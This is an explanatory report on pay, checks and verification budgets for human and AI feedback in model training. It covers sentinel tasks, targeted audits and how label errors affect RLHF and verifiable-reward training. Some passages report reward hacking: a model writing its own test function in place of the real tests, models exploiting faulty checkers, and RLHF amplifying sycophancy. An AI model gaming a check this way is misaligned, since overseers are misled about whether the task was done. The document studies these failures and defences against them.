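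In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to accept the AI system's answer when it was confident and ask people about the rest, which gave them a reason to work on every item they saw. With GPT-4o, the model used in the experiment, this policy would send 45.5% of statements to people and raise accuracy by 2.3 percentage points over using the model alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, it would send 13.9% and add only 0.4 points, if people respond to a given probability as they did in the experiment. A developer with a very good assistant may have little to gain from human review, however well it designs the pay.

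The principal can also direct bonuses to the items on which people are most likely to help. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that accepting worse advice can be rational even for someone who knows exactly how accurate it is. If r is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the cost of solving the item, a person with accuracy P accepts any advice whose accuracy is at least

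P − λ/r,

assuming that wrong answers carry no penalty. If a correct answer earns 6 cents and solving takes 1 cent's worth of effort, someone who would be right 90% of the time accepts advice that is right only 74% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues tested two remedies with 180 people who classified distorted photographs. One group received the ordinary reward for each correct answer. The other two groups received half that reward, plus a bonus for correct answers they worked out themselves. One could earn the bonus on every photograph. The other could earn twice the bonus, but only when the AI system's confidence was low. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results, while the bonus on every photograph encouraged people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra money.

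### When workers choose how much to check

In the delegation model of Huang and colleagues, a worker who gives a task to an AI system instead of doing it by hand can accept the result or check it, and redoes the task after finding a mistake. The chance of success when a worker delegates is

pₐ + (1 − pₐ) · φ · p_w,

where pₐ is the AI system's accuracy, p_w is the worker's accuracy by hand, and φ is the chance that the worker notices an AI mistake. More careful checking raises φ, but each further improvement takes more effort. Workers also differ in how much they notice for the same effort.

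A better AI system can make some people's work worse. In an example based on Huang and colleagues' default numbers, a worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. Working by hand costs 1 and succeeds 75% of the time, so its expected payoff is 3.5. Delegating without checking has an expected payoff of 3.1 if the AI system is 65% accurate and 3.8 if it is 70% accurate. When the system improves from 65% to 70%, a worker who is poor at spotting mistakes therefore switches from working by hand to delegating without checking, and the accuracy of the finished work falls from 75% to 70%.

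A worker who is good at spotting mistakes can benefit from the same system. When checking skill is set high in the model, this worker would notice about 58% of the mistakes made by the 70% accurate system and raise final accuracy to about 83%. Two workers who were equally accurate by hand would then differ by 13 points. A developer who adds an AI assistant may therefore need to test providers again, this time on how well they find mistakes in its suggestions.

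Huang and colleagues also study a reward for the act of checking, which leads more workers to check and reduces the loss of quality, but the employer has to be able to see the checking. A developer could record whether a provider opened a source document, but not whether they read it. Sentinel tasks can reward checks that the developer cannot see.

Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays to show how employers could estimate the model from real data. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 cases when working alone. With AI help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI system alone did so in 14. If the clinician had fully delegated the readings and then checked them, as the model assumes, these figures would mean that the clinician noticed only about 9% of the system's mistakes. The two-case difference between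 working alone and with AI help could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of their theory.

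## Choosing which items to check under a fixed budget

A developer with an AI assistant can accept the assistant's answer on most items, pay providers to review the rest, and check some of the reviews. Usually one budget covers all of this, so spending more on bonuses or checks leaves less for feedback. In most of the calculations so far, every item had the same chance of being checked. When some items are more likely to be wrong, or their errors do more harm, the principal can get more from the same budget by choosing which ones to check.

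### Choosing items, sentinels and bonuses together

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* works out which items a principal should check to estimate an average, such as the share of its model's answers that contain a factual error. The assistant first gives a verdict on every answer, and the principal then picks some answers for human review. It turns a share ρ of these into sentinel tasks, in which it shows the reviewer a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus b for correcting it. The reviewer also receives fixed pay w₀ for every item reviewed.

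The estimate starts from the average of the assistant's verdicts and adds the corrections that providers make on ordinary items. Each correction also represents errors that nobody caught, so the principal divides it by the chance of catching such an error, π(1 − ρ)e. Here π is the probability of picking the item for review, and e is the provider's effort, the chance that they notice a wrong suggestion. If π is 32%, ρ is 20% and e is 78%, one correction counts as five.

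Large weights make the estimate unstable. The part of its variance that the principal can influence is proportional to the average over all items of

τ / [π(1 − ρ)e],

where τ is the expected squared error of the assistant's prediction. For a yes-or-no verdict, τ is simply the probability that the assistant is wrong. The principal minimises this average subject to its budget. A reviewed item costs w₀ + ρbe on average, plus any cost of preparing sentinels.

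The best review probability, π, is proportional to √τ. If the assistant is wrong 16% of the time on one kind of item and 1% of the time on another, the principal should review the riskier kind four times as often, not 16 times. Suppose the principal has 500 items of each kind and a budget of 200 reviews. Under the square-root rule, it reviews 160 of the riskier items and 40 of the safer ones, which cuts this part of the variance by 26% compared with an even split. Reviewing in proportion to the error rate would be no better than an even split, because it would leave only about 12 reviews for the safer items, and any error found there would count as more than 40 errors.

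Sentinels involve a different trade-off. More of them make providers try harder, but the principal learns nothing new from a sentinel and has to pay for it. As in the earlier example, effort costs the provider e²/2 dollars, so they choose e = ρb. If preparing sentinels costs almost nothing, the best share for a given bonus is

ρ = [√(w₀(w₀ + b²)) − w₀] / b².

The table applies this to fixed pay of $1 and a budget of $1,000.

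| Bonus | Sentinel share | Effort | Sentinels | Ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 24% | 0.72 | 158 | 500 |
| $4 | 19.5% | 0.78 | 121 | 500 |
| $10 | 9% | 0.90 | 50 | 500 |

At the best share, the fixed pay for ordinary items uses exactly half the budget, so the number of ordinary items never changes. A larger bonus improves the estimate only by raising effort.

The assistant's error rate doesn't appear in the formula for the share. It affects the variance only through τ, and a change in τ multiplies the variance by the same factor at every share. With a $4 bonus, the best share is 19.5% whether the assistant is wrong on 10% of items or on 1%. But the providers correct far fewer mistakes at the lower error rate. If every item is equally risky, they would correct about 4 mistakes among the 500 ordinary items, compared with about 39 at the higher rate.

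The formula applies when the bonus is fixed. If the principal could choose both, it would make sentinels ever rarer and the bonus ever larger, as it would with unlimited bonuses for passing rare checks. With a $100 bonus, for example, sentinels on only 1% of items would produce almost full effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* also solves the reverse case, where the share of sentinels is fixed. The best bonus is then √w₀/ρ, and the principal spends as much on bonuses as on fixed pay. With $1 of fixed pay and a 10% share, the bonus is $10.

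The principal also has to know how much effort providers are making. If it assumes that they catch 78% of errors but they actually catch 39%, its estimate removes only half of the assistant's bias. The principal can detect this problem by counting how many sentinels the providers correct. With 121 sentinels, the count would typically measure effort to within about four percentage points, if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

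### What the budget experiments tested

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* tests the design on two existing datasets. The first is a Pew Research Center survey about the messages Joe Biden and Donald Trump gave after the 2020 US election. A model used demographic information to predict whether each respondent approved of them, and the goal was to estimate average approval. With the second, a protein dataset, the goal was to use predictions from the AI system AlphaFold to estimate how strongly phosphorylation, a chemical change to a protein, is linked to regions with no fixed structure.

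Of the three other methods in the comparison, one used only human labels, one combined AI predictions with labels for randomly chosen items, and one combined AI predictions with labels for items on which the AI was uncertain. Pay in all three was high enough to produce an effort of 0.8. The sentinel design reached an equally narrow confidence interval with about 80% less money on the survey and about 70% less on the proteins.

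The simulated providers chose their effort exactly as the theory predicts, so the savings show what the design would achieve if real people behave the same way. None of the three other methods used sentinels, so the results don't separate the benefit of a better pay scheme from the benefit of choosing items, sentinels and bonuses jointly.

The design's savings may also be overstated. The paper's printed algorithm counts fixed pay and the cost of preparing sentinels against the budget, but not bonuses, which under the paper's own rule should equal the fixed pay. If the simulations used the same accounting, the true savings could be as low as 60% and 40%.

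### Checking the items most likely to be wrong

Providers' mistakes are partly predictable too. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) used Apple's records of people rating search results for music, videos and apps to train a model to predict which ratings an expert would overturn. The model used clues such as the rater's recent error rate, experience and time spent on the item. Its predictions were only moderately accurate, but the 100 music ratings it ranked as most suspicious were more than four times as likely to be wrong as ratings picked at random. Finding 80% of the errors took about 3,000 checks instead of 5,000.

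Targeted checks make providers look worse than they are, as Peters and colleagues warn. Suppose a provider labels 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong, 40 of them among 100 suspicious items and 60 among the other 900. If the principal checks 50 suspicious items and 45 others, it will typically find 20 errors in the first group and 3 in the second. The error rate among the checked items is then 24%, although the true rate is 10%. The principal can correct this by weighting each error by how many items its check represents. Each of the 20 errors counts twice and each of the 3 errors counts 20 times, which gives an estimate of 100 errors in 1,000 items. A principal that used the raw pass rate to set pay would penalize providers for working on difficult items.

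*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses similar weights to measure errors in 33,403 labels of wildlife in Kenya. Companies buy biodiversity credits to pay landowners for conservation, and the payments depend on such records. The harm from an error depends on its type. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common, related species may change little. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, and experts' corrections reduced it to 4.94.

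Lin and colleagues' method sends experts mainly to large groups of records where corrections could change the score most, and chooses the rest at random in case its predictions are wrong. It typically needed 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. The same statistical method with random checks needed 814, and an older method needed 4,021, so better statistics saved far more checks than targeting did. Targeting helped more with complicated scores such as diversity, where it cut the number of checks by 36% to 71%. But on a dataset of names in news text, it only reduced the number of checks needed to estimate the error rate from 293 to 281. Lin and colleagues expect small gains whenever all the groups are about equally uncertain.

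Dividing checks poorly among groups of items can give a less accurate estimate than choosing items at random. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated checks of GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of exam questions. They grouped the answers by the model's reported confidence, then used 200 checks to estimate its overall accuracy. With the same number of checks in every group, the estimate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points, whereas a simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points. Checking in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points. Equal numbers did worse because most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so too many checks went to the small ones.

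### Checking where a false reward does most harm

Developers face a similar choice when they use a cheap automatic check instead of a person to reward a model during training. The model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one coding exercise, models learned to write their own test function, which the grading program ran in place of the real tests.

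Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the cheap check's records would look the same whether the answers it accepted were right or wrong, so collecting more of them can't reveal false passes. The developer needs some independent audits, but doesn't have to audit everything if the correction from those audits outweighs the pressure towards false passes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, ask which answers to audit. In the training method they study, the model gives several answers to each problem, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. A false pass gains most when few other answers pass. If k of K answers pass and the rest fail, the push towards each passing answer is

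√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)].

In a group of 16 answers, this value is 3.75 for a passing answer if it is the only one that passes, and 0.56 if twelve pass. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest passes first, and check all the passing answers in a group together.

In the coding exercise, with targeted audits of a third of passing answers, false passes fell from about a quarter of all answers to nearly zero within ten training steps. When the groups to audit were chosen at random under the same budget rule, 36% to 52% of answers were false passes by the end. Targeting also used about half as many audits, because the budget was a share of passing answers and fewer answers passed once the hacking stopped.

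Li and colleagues found that auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked only with a large enough budget and a severe enough penalty. Auditing 20% of passing answers was enough, but with 10%, 40% to 45% of answers were still false passes at the end. A normal pass earned 3.5 points, a normal failure 0.5, and a caught false pass −2.5. When a caught false pass earned 0.5 instead, auditing the groups with the fewest passes was no better than auditing random groups. A developer can give a model negative rewards for free, but limited liability prevents it from making a human provider's pay negative.

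The experiments used small models, only 40 training steps, and cheap audits that were assumed to be correct. If the stronger check also misses some errors, training could push the model towards those errors.

### Paying for a second opinion

A principal can also use a cheap signal to decide which items should get an expensive check. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of a customer buying computer code from an AI service. Testing whether the code compiles costs almost nothing, while hiring a programmer to review it is expensive. The contract specifies which test results lead to a review, what the seller earns if there is no review, and what it earns for each possible result if there is one.

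Saig and colleagues call these adaptive contracts. In their question-answering exercise, the customer buys human comparisons only for short answers. The best contract pays 47 cents for a short answer that beats a reference answer, nothing for one that doesn't, and 3 cents for any long answer. In the coding exercise, the best design runs 3 tests first and runs 17 more only if the first results warrant it.

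Once the customer has decided which first results to inspect, the best payments are easy to compute. Choosing those results is harder because each additional possible result doubles the number of inspection rules. Saig and colleagues prove that even approximating the best contract is intractable in general. The problem becomes tractable if the seller has only a few options, or if the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive option. In the second case, at least one of the best contracts pays for only one combination of results.

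An AI judge could provide the first signal for human feedback. Suppose a judge that costs almost nothing is right on 80% of two-choice items, and its mistakes are unrelated to the provider's. As in the main example, careful work costs 50 cents and raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, an expert check costs $4, and an uncorrected error costs $20. The judge would therefore disagree with a careful provider on 26% of items and with a careless one on 50%.

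| What the principal checks | Expected pay | Expert checks | Remaining errors | Total per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 79% of items | $1.46 | $3.16 | $0.42 | $5.04 |
| No items, with pay based on the judge's verdict | $1.54 | $0 | $2.00 | $3.54 |
| Every item on which the judge disagrees | $1.44 | $1.04 | $0.40 | $2.88 |

In the last row, the provider earns $1.56 unless the expert finds the answer wrong. If checks are random, the principal would do better to have experts label everything for $4, but second opinions make hiring providers worthwhile again.

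The second opinion saves only 10 cents in pay compared with using the judge's verdict alone. Its main benefit is that the expert corrects four fifths of the errors by looking at about a quarter of the items. If an error cost less than about $11.70, the principal should rely on the judge's verdict alone, although careful providers would then lose pay for correct answers on 18% of items.

The AI judge has to be good at telling right answers from wrong ones, which its overall accuracy may not show. If 90% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no wrong answers. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on text questions. Only 6 pairings would have reduced the number of human labels needed to measure the model's accuracy, even if running the judge cost nothing. No pairing would have reduced it on questions with images.

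### When providers can predict the checks

Targeting can weaken incentives if providers know which items the principal will check. In the main example, pay of $2.24 makes care worthwhile when the chance of a check is at least 56%. Suppose long and short items are equally common, and the principal checks 90% of long items and 22% of short ones, so the average is still 56%. Providers who don't know the rule will be careful on everything, but those who do will be careful only on long items, and their accuracy on short ones will fall to 50%.

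The incentive condition therefore has to hold separately for every kind of item that providers can recognise. If effort raises accuracy by Δ on one kind, the verification rate for that kind must be at least c/(wΔ). This can conflict with the aim of finding errors. Items on which an AI assistant is nearly always right contain few errors, but keeping providers careful on them takes more checks or more pay because effort raises accuracy so little.

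Checks that depend on the provider's answer can strengthen incentives instead. In the example with the AI judge, the expert checks only 26% of a careful provider's items but 80% of the wrong answers. Knowing the rule doesn't help a provider who can't predict the judge's choice. But if the provider can run the same AI model, copying its answers avoids every check and earns $1.56 an item for no effort, while careful work nets only 94 cents. Random checks wouldn't easily fix this, because the copied answers are right 80% of the time. Even if the expert checked every item, pay would have to rise to $5 to make care worthwhile. The signal used to choose which items to check should therefore come from something the provider can't see or reproduce.

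Partial predictability does less damage. In one simulation of the sentinel design, providers thought that an ordinary item's chance of being a sentinel was four fifths of what the principal intended. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* reports that the estimates were somewhat less precise but still better than those of the three other methods.

Providers can also predict checks from how the principal has treated them. A principal that focuses its checks on providers with poor records gives everyone a reason to earn a good one, but those who already have one may start making less effort.

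A long period without checks may lead people to expect fewer checks. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that can't tell whether an inspector is unwilling to audit it or lacks the capacity. After enough missed audits, every firm that acts strategically breaks the rules, even if every inspector who is able to audit tries as hard as possible. A provider whose items never look suspicious could similarly conclude that nobody is checking. Telling each provider how many of their items the principal has checked would help, as long as the number isn't close to zero.

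A developer could avoid much of the conflict by using separate checks to set pay and to correct errors. It could check a random sample of each provider's items and base pay only on those, then use the rest of its checks on items where errors are likely or would be harmful. When pay depends on a whole week's results, a few random checks per provider may be enough for incentives, which leaves most of the budget for corrections. The random checks still have to cover every kind of item that providers can tell apart, including those where the developer expects no errors.

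## What wrong feedback costs the trained model

The best verification rate depends on the error loss, L, which is $10, $20 or $25 in most of the worked examples so far. A developer can estimate L by training the same model on feedback with different known error rates and comparing the results.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose the dataset has N items, and raising the share of wrong items from ε₁ to ε₂ lowers the trained model's score by D points. If each point is worth V dollars to the principal, then

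L ≈ V · D / [N(ε₂ − ε₁)],

where N(ε₂ − ε₁) is the number of extra wrong items.

The results in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) can be used to estimate how many wrong answers lower a model's accuracy by one point. Zhu and Kang trained a model on maths problems and replaced some of the reference answers with wrong ones. With 10% of the answers wrong, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points, or one point for about every 850 wrong answers if every run used the full set of 12,769 problems. They also trained models to turn questions into database queries, using 600 examples from a public dataset, 372 of which contained mistakes by human annotators. Models trained on corrected versions scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher, or one point for every 31 to 65 examples corrected.

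If a point is worth $1,000, L is about $1.20 for the maths problems and $15 to $33 for the database queries. The tasks and models differ, but dataset size probably explains part of the difference in L, since one of 600 items has more influence than one of 12,769. A developer who buys a few hundred expert judgments therefore has more reason to correct each one than a developer who buys a million quick ones.

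In both experiments, a program set the rewards by comparing the model's answer with the reference. But the database queries contained real human mistakes, so the results on them are some of the closest evidence of how much human error harms a trained model.

### Error rates in preference data

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) has the best-known measurements for preferences. It gathers published error rates and counts a preference as wrong if it disagreed with a reference such as an expert's choice. Crowd workers were wrong on 19% to 37% of comparisons in one benchmark, and reward models were wrong on 21% to 37% in four datasets.

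These figures probably overstate carelessness, since two careful people will disagree 32% of the time on an item that splits opinion 80 to 20.

Gao and colleagues then tested how errors affect training on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They used a large reward model as the perfect judge, with no human feedback, and corrupted 5% to 50% of its preferences before training a small language model on them with DPO. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the perfect judge rated the trained model's answer higher than the untrained model's.

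Below a 30% error rate, 10 more points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% and did harm only at 50%, where the preferences were random. L therefore depends on the error rate, and the same correction is worth several times more in a very noisy dataset than in a fairly clean one.

People sometimes quote this result without its condition. For example, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 30% loss from a 10% increase in errors, which applies only when errors are already common. The paper's own contribution is a training method that doesn't assume every item is equally likely to be wrong. The method estimates each item's chance of error from features such as the length of the answers. It gives no weight to an item with a 50% chance of error, and reverses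 the preference if the chance is higher and the model's own judgment is uncertain.

Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of error did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate. But none of the three consistently favoured a particular feature, such as longer answers, and later work found that errors that do matter a great deal.

### Why random errors partly average out

Random flips weaken a recorded preference in the same way as providers who toss a coin. If each preference flips with probability p, the popular answer's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2p. As long as p is below 50%, the popular answer still leads on average, and the principal can measure its lead more precisely by collecting more items. For close comparisons, measuring the lead with the same relative precision takes about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many items as it would without flips.

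This also sets an upper limit on L, because the principal can make up for a random error by buying about 4/(1 − 2p) extra items instead of correcting it.

| Random error rate | Lead that remains | Items needed for the same precision | Extra items that offset one more error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many | 5 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times as many | 7 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times as many | 10 |
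| 40% | 20% | 25 times as many | 20 |

In the main example, a careful item costs $4.35 and is wrong 10% of the time. A random error then costs the principal at most about $22, however valuable the model is, provided more items of the same kind are available. A check finds an error one time in ten, so its corrections are worth at most about $2.20, less than the $4 the check costs. The principal would still need some checks to keep providers careful, but it shouldn't add more just to correct random errors.

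Experiments with automatic rewards support the idea that training can tolerate random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 374 programming problems. The model wrote several programs for each problem, and software tests scored them. The researchers randomly reversed all the test results for some problems, so that the worst program looked best. At reversal rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one point of the 89% reached with correct tests. At 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially.

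The factor 1 − 2p again explains this. Reversing all the results for a problem exactly reverses the training update, so at a 20% reversal rate the average update is 60% as strong and still in the right direction. A flipped human preference similarly swaps the winner and the loser, so some of this tolerance may extend to people's random mistakes.

However, the uncertainty at a 20% error rate allows for a loss of 2.9 points. When Plesner and colleagues instead independently flipped the results of 10% of individual tests or whole programs, the best score fell from 90% to between 85% and 86%. The researchers also drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem. Developers record a human preference once and may train on it several times, so a wrong label stays wrong and only labels on other items can help average out the error.

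### How cheap a judge can be

Real judges' mistakes are more systematic than random errors, but some cheap judges still work well. For *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. AI judges marked the answers against lists of criteria, and three leading AI models later graded the results. Two human experts reviewed 50 of one grader's verdicts and found no mistakes.

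With Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, as the judge, the trained 8B model scored on average one point lower than with the best judge tried. It achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost about 99% less than with the leading models' protocol. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy achieved 82% of the improvement on average, but only 46% on the full set of medical questions. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer starting a new task might not choose as well. They also never trained a model with the most expensive graders, so nobody knows whether those would have produced a better one.

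### Errors that a model learns to repeat

A judge's mistake does more harm if the model can learn to cause it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a program that checked arithmetic answers and used its feedback to train two small models. With correct checks, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
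|---|---|
| Gives the wrong verdict at random on 20% of right or wrong answers | Improves more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Improves much more slowly |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

One model evaded the ban on English by answering in Chinese. Wrongly rejecting good answers slowed training but did not reward bad ones. The two trigger words had different effects because the checker accepted both, so training reinforced each word along with the habit that came with it. A model that began with "Certainly!" usually went on to solve the problem properly, while one that mentioned Python wrote code, made up its output and gave that as the answer.

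Moya and colleagues, who proved that a cheap check's false passes can't be detected from its own records, also trained a model using a checker with this fault. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After training, the model's answers passed the check 99.4% of the time but were correct only 2.2% of the time.

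Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of errors usually matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. False passes that a model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin its training. This largely explains why Plesner's teams found that models tolerated errors, while Zhu and Kang found losses. In Zhu and Kang's maths experiment, the wrong answers came from the model being trained, so training rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. A correction designed for random errors didn't help, even when it used the true error rate.

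The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

### Systematic errors in human feedback

A reward model trained on providers' judgments can learn the providers' shared habits, and the language model can then exploit those habits. The language model can't exploit a provider directly, as it can an automatic judge, because the provider's finished judgments don't change in response to it.

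*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the effect of wrong feedback on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In standard RLHF, training ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If agreeing with a false claim earns a reward g higher than correcting it, training multiplies the odds of agreeing rather than correcting by e^(βg).

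For example, suppose providers choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time when the user is wrong. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward gap of 0.2. If the original model agreed with false claims 30% of the time and β is 10, the trained model will agree with them 76% of the time. Collecting ten times as many judgments from the same providers would only give a more precise estimate of this bias.

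Feedback providers do seem to prefer answers that match the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing human preference data that found this tendency. It also argues that changes in a rater's state can bias a reward model in a similar way, and proposes an audit to detect them. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

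Providers who copy the same AI assistant also make systematic errors, because they share its mistakes. Ten people who each make their own mistakes on 5% of items will mostly get different items wrong. Replacing the providers with a panel of AI judges may not help much, because according to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading AI judges amount to only about two independent votes.

### How much verification keeps training on course

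A few accurate checks can counter a large systematic error if training uses them well. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic with a reward model it could exploit. With this reward alone, accuracy fell from 82% to 32%. When a verifier also checked 5% of the responses, accuracy reached 98%, the same as when it checked every response.

The method starts with a cheap prediction, Ŷ, of whether a response is right. If the verifier checks the response with probability q and finds the true result Y, the reward becomes

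Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ)/q.

Without a check, the reward stays at Ŷ. Suppose the prediction scores a wrong answer as fully correct, so Ŷ is 1 and Y is 0. If q is 5%, the model's reward is 1 in 19 cases out of 20 and −19 in the other, which averages to zero. The model therefore gains nothing on average by exploiting the prediction, however rare the checks are, although rarer checks make the reward vary more.

Other experiments needed more checks. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker on every tenth training step prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Moya and colleagues raised accuracy from 2.2% to 95.2% by auditing a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the training.

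In all three cases, programs did the checking, and the tasks had exact answers. The results suggest that checking a modest share of human feedback can also limit a systematic error, but a developer can't simply adopt 5% as a target. An expert who shares the providers' preference for agreeable answers would approve those answers no matter how many items the expert checked.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

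Suppose the longer answer is better on 90% of items. One group of feedback providers reads carefully but errs on a random 10% of items. Another group always picks the longer answer. Both groups are 90% accurate, and a check of 100 random items from either group would find about ten mistakes. But when the shorter answer is better, the careful group chooses it 90% of the time and the other group never does. A model trained on the second group's choices would learn to always prefer the longer answer.

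In experiments with automatic judges, too, accuracy alone did not determine how good the trained model was. On the hardest medical questions, Plesner and colleagues tried two judges that scored about 0.76 out of 1 for agreement with the leading models. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced one of the best models, while training with Qwen3 8B, which was judging a copy of itself, left the model worse than before. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

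A developer who estimates L by flipping labels at random will therefore get an estimate for random errors, which may be far too low for the errors its providers make. It would do better to follow Zhu and Kang's database experiment by having experts correct a sample of real feedback, then training one model on the original sample and another on the corrected one.

If L is low and the errors look random, the principal should spend less on checks and more on items, and may not even need careful work. When careful work is 90% accurate and careless work 70%, one careful item carries about as much information as four careless ones. A careful item cost $6.07 in the earlier example with these accuracies, so careless items would be the better buy at less than about $1.52 each. This doesn't hold if providers reach 70% by accepting an assistant's suggestions, because more items would then repeat the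 same mistakes.

To catch a systematic error, the principal should check feedback where the error would show, such as on gold questions for which the shorter answer is better. On 50 of these, the careful group above would get about 5 wrong, while the other group would get all 50 wrong. If the instructions caused the error by leading people to reward length, the principal should rewrite them, since paying more for care would only make providers follow the bad instructions more closely.

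## What experiments and labelling firms show about pay and checks

The models assume that providers work more carefully when their pay depends on checks. Experiments with online workers support this for some tasks, but only if trying harder improves the result and the bonus is large enough to matter. Many buyers of feedback rely more on entry tests, reviewers and the threat of removal than on bonuses.

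### Paying more and paying for quality

Higher pay alone may get more work done without making it more accurate. In a 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts of Yahoo Research asked people to put jumbled traffic-camera images back in order. The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction* reports that better-paid people did more work but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which Mason and Watts believe is why the extra money didn't make them try harder. The article mentions a bonus for accuracy but doesn't give its terms, so the experiment is better evidence about the level of pay than about pay tied to checks.

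Ho, Suri and colleagues (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, 2015) tested the effect of tying pay to quality. They hired 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to proofread articles to which the researchers had added 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone could earn 50 cents for the task. One group could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. A second group got the extra dollar whatever they found, and a third had no bonus.

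People offered the quality bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus. So did people given the unconditional dollar, but the quality bonus was cheaper because just under half of the workers earned it. Average pay was 97 cents in the quality-bonus group and $1.50 in the unconditional group.

The unconditional dollar seems to have helped because workers feared losing their pay. An employer on Mechanical Turk can reject finished work, and the worker then loses the pay and gets a lower approval rating. Ho and colleagues promised some workers that they would be paid if they found just one mistake. Without a bonus, workers with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Flat pay on the site therefore works partly like pay tied to checks. Mason and Watts may have seen no such effect because their instructions had made clear how good the work had to be.

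Ho and colleagues add these beliefs to the usual principal-agent model. If p is the basic pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of producing work of quality q, the worker chooses q to maximise

p · P(paid | q) + b · P(bonus | q) − c(q).

Both probabilities are the worker's own guesses, and the principal's real verification rate affects incentives only by changing those guesses. Checks that workers don't know about therefore have no effect on incentives. Workers who fear rejection may be careful even if the principal hardly ever checks.

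### When a bonus improves the work

The dollar bonus helped on only two of the four tasks that Ho and colleagues tried.

| Task | Workers | Link between time and quality | Effect of a $1 quality bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Better than flat pay of either $0.50 or $1.50 |
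| Copying out handwriting | 220 | None found | No significant effect |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | None found | No significant effect |

On the handwriting task, workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. On the speech task they got only 75.4% right, but the bonus still made no difference, probably because they couldn't make out the words however hard they listened. In the models' terms, the accuracy gap Δ was close to zero.

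A principal can check for this problem before offering a bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest a small trial with fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer on the task do it better. The trial is cheap but can mislead, since people who take longer may also differ in ability. With preference data, a developer could compare the time people spend with their accuracy on gold questions.

The size of the bonus matters too. When Ho and colleagues offered 5 cents, 50 cents or a dollar for good proofreading, the 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, and raising the bonus from 50 cents to a dollar added less than the first 50 cents did. They think small bonuses explain some earlier disappointing results, such as a study that offered a 3-cent bonus on basic pay of 30 cents and found almost no improvement.

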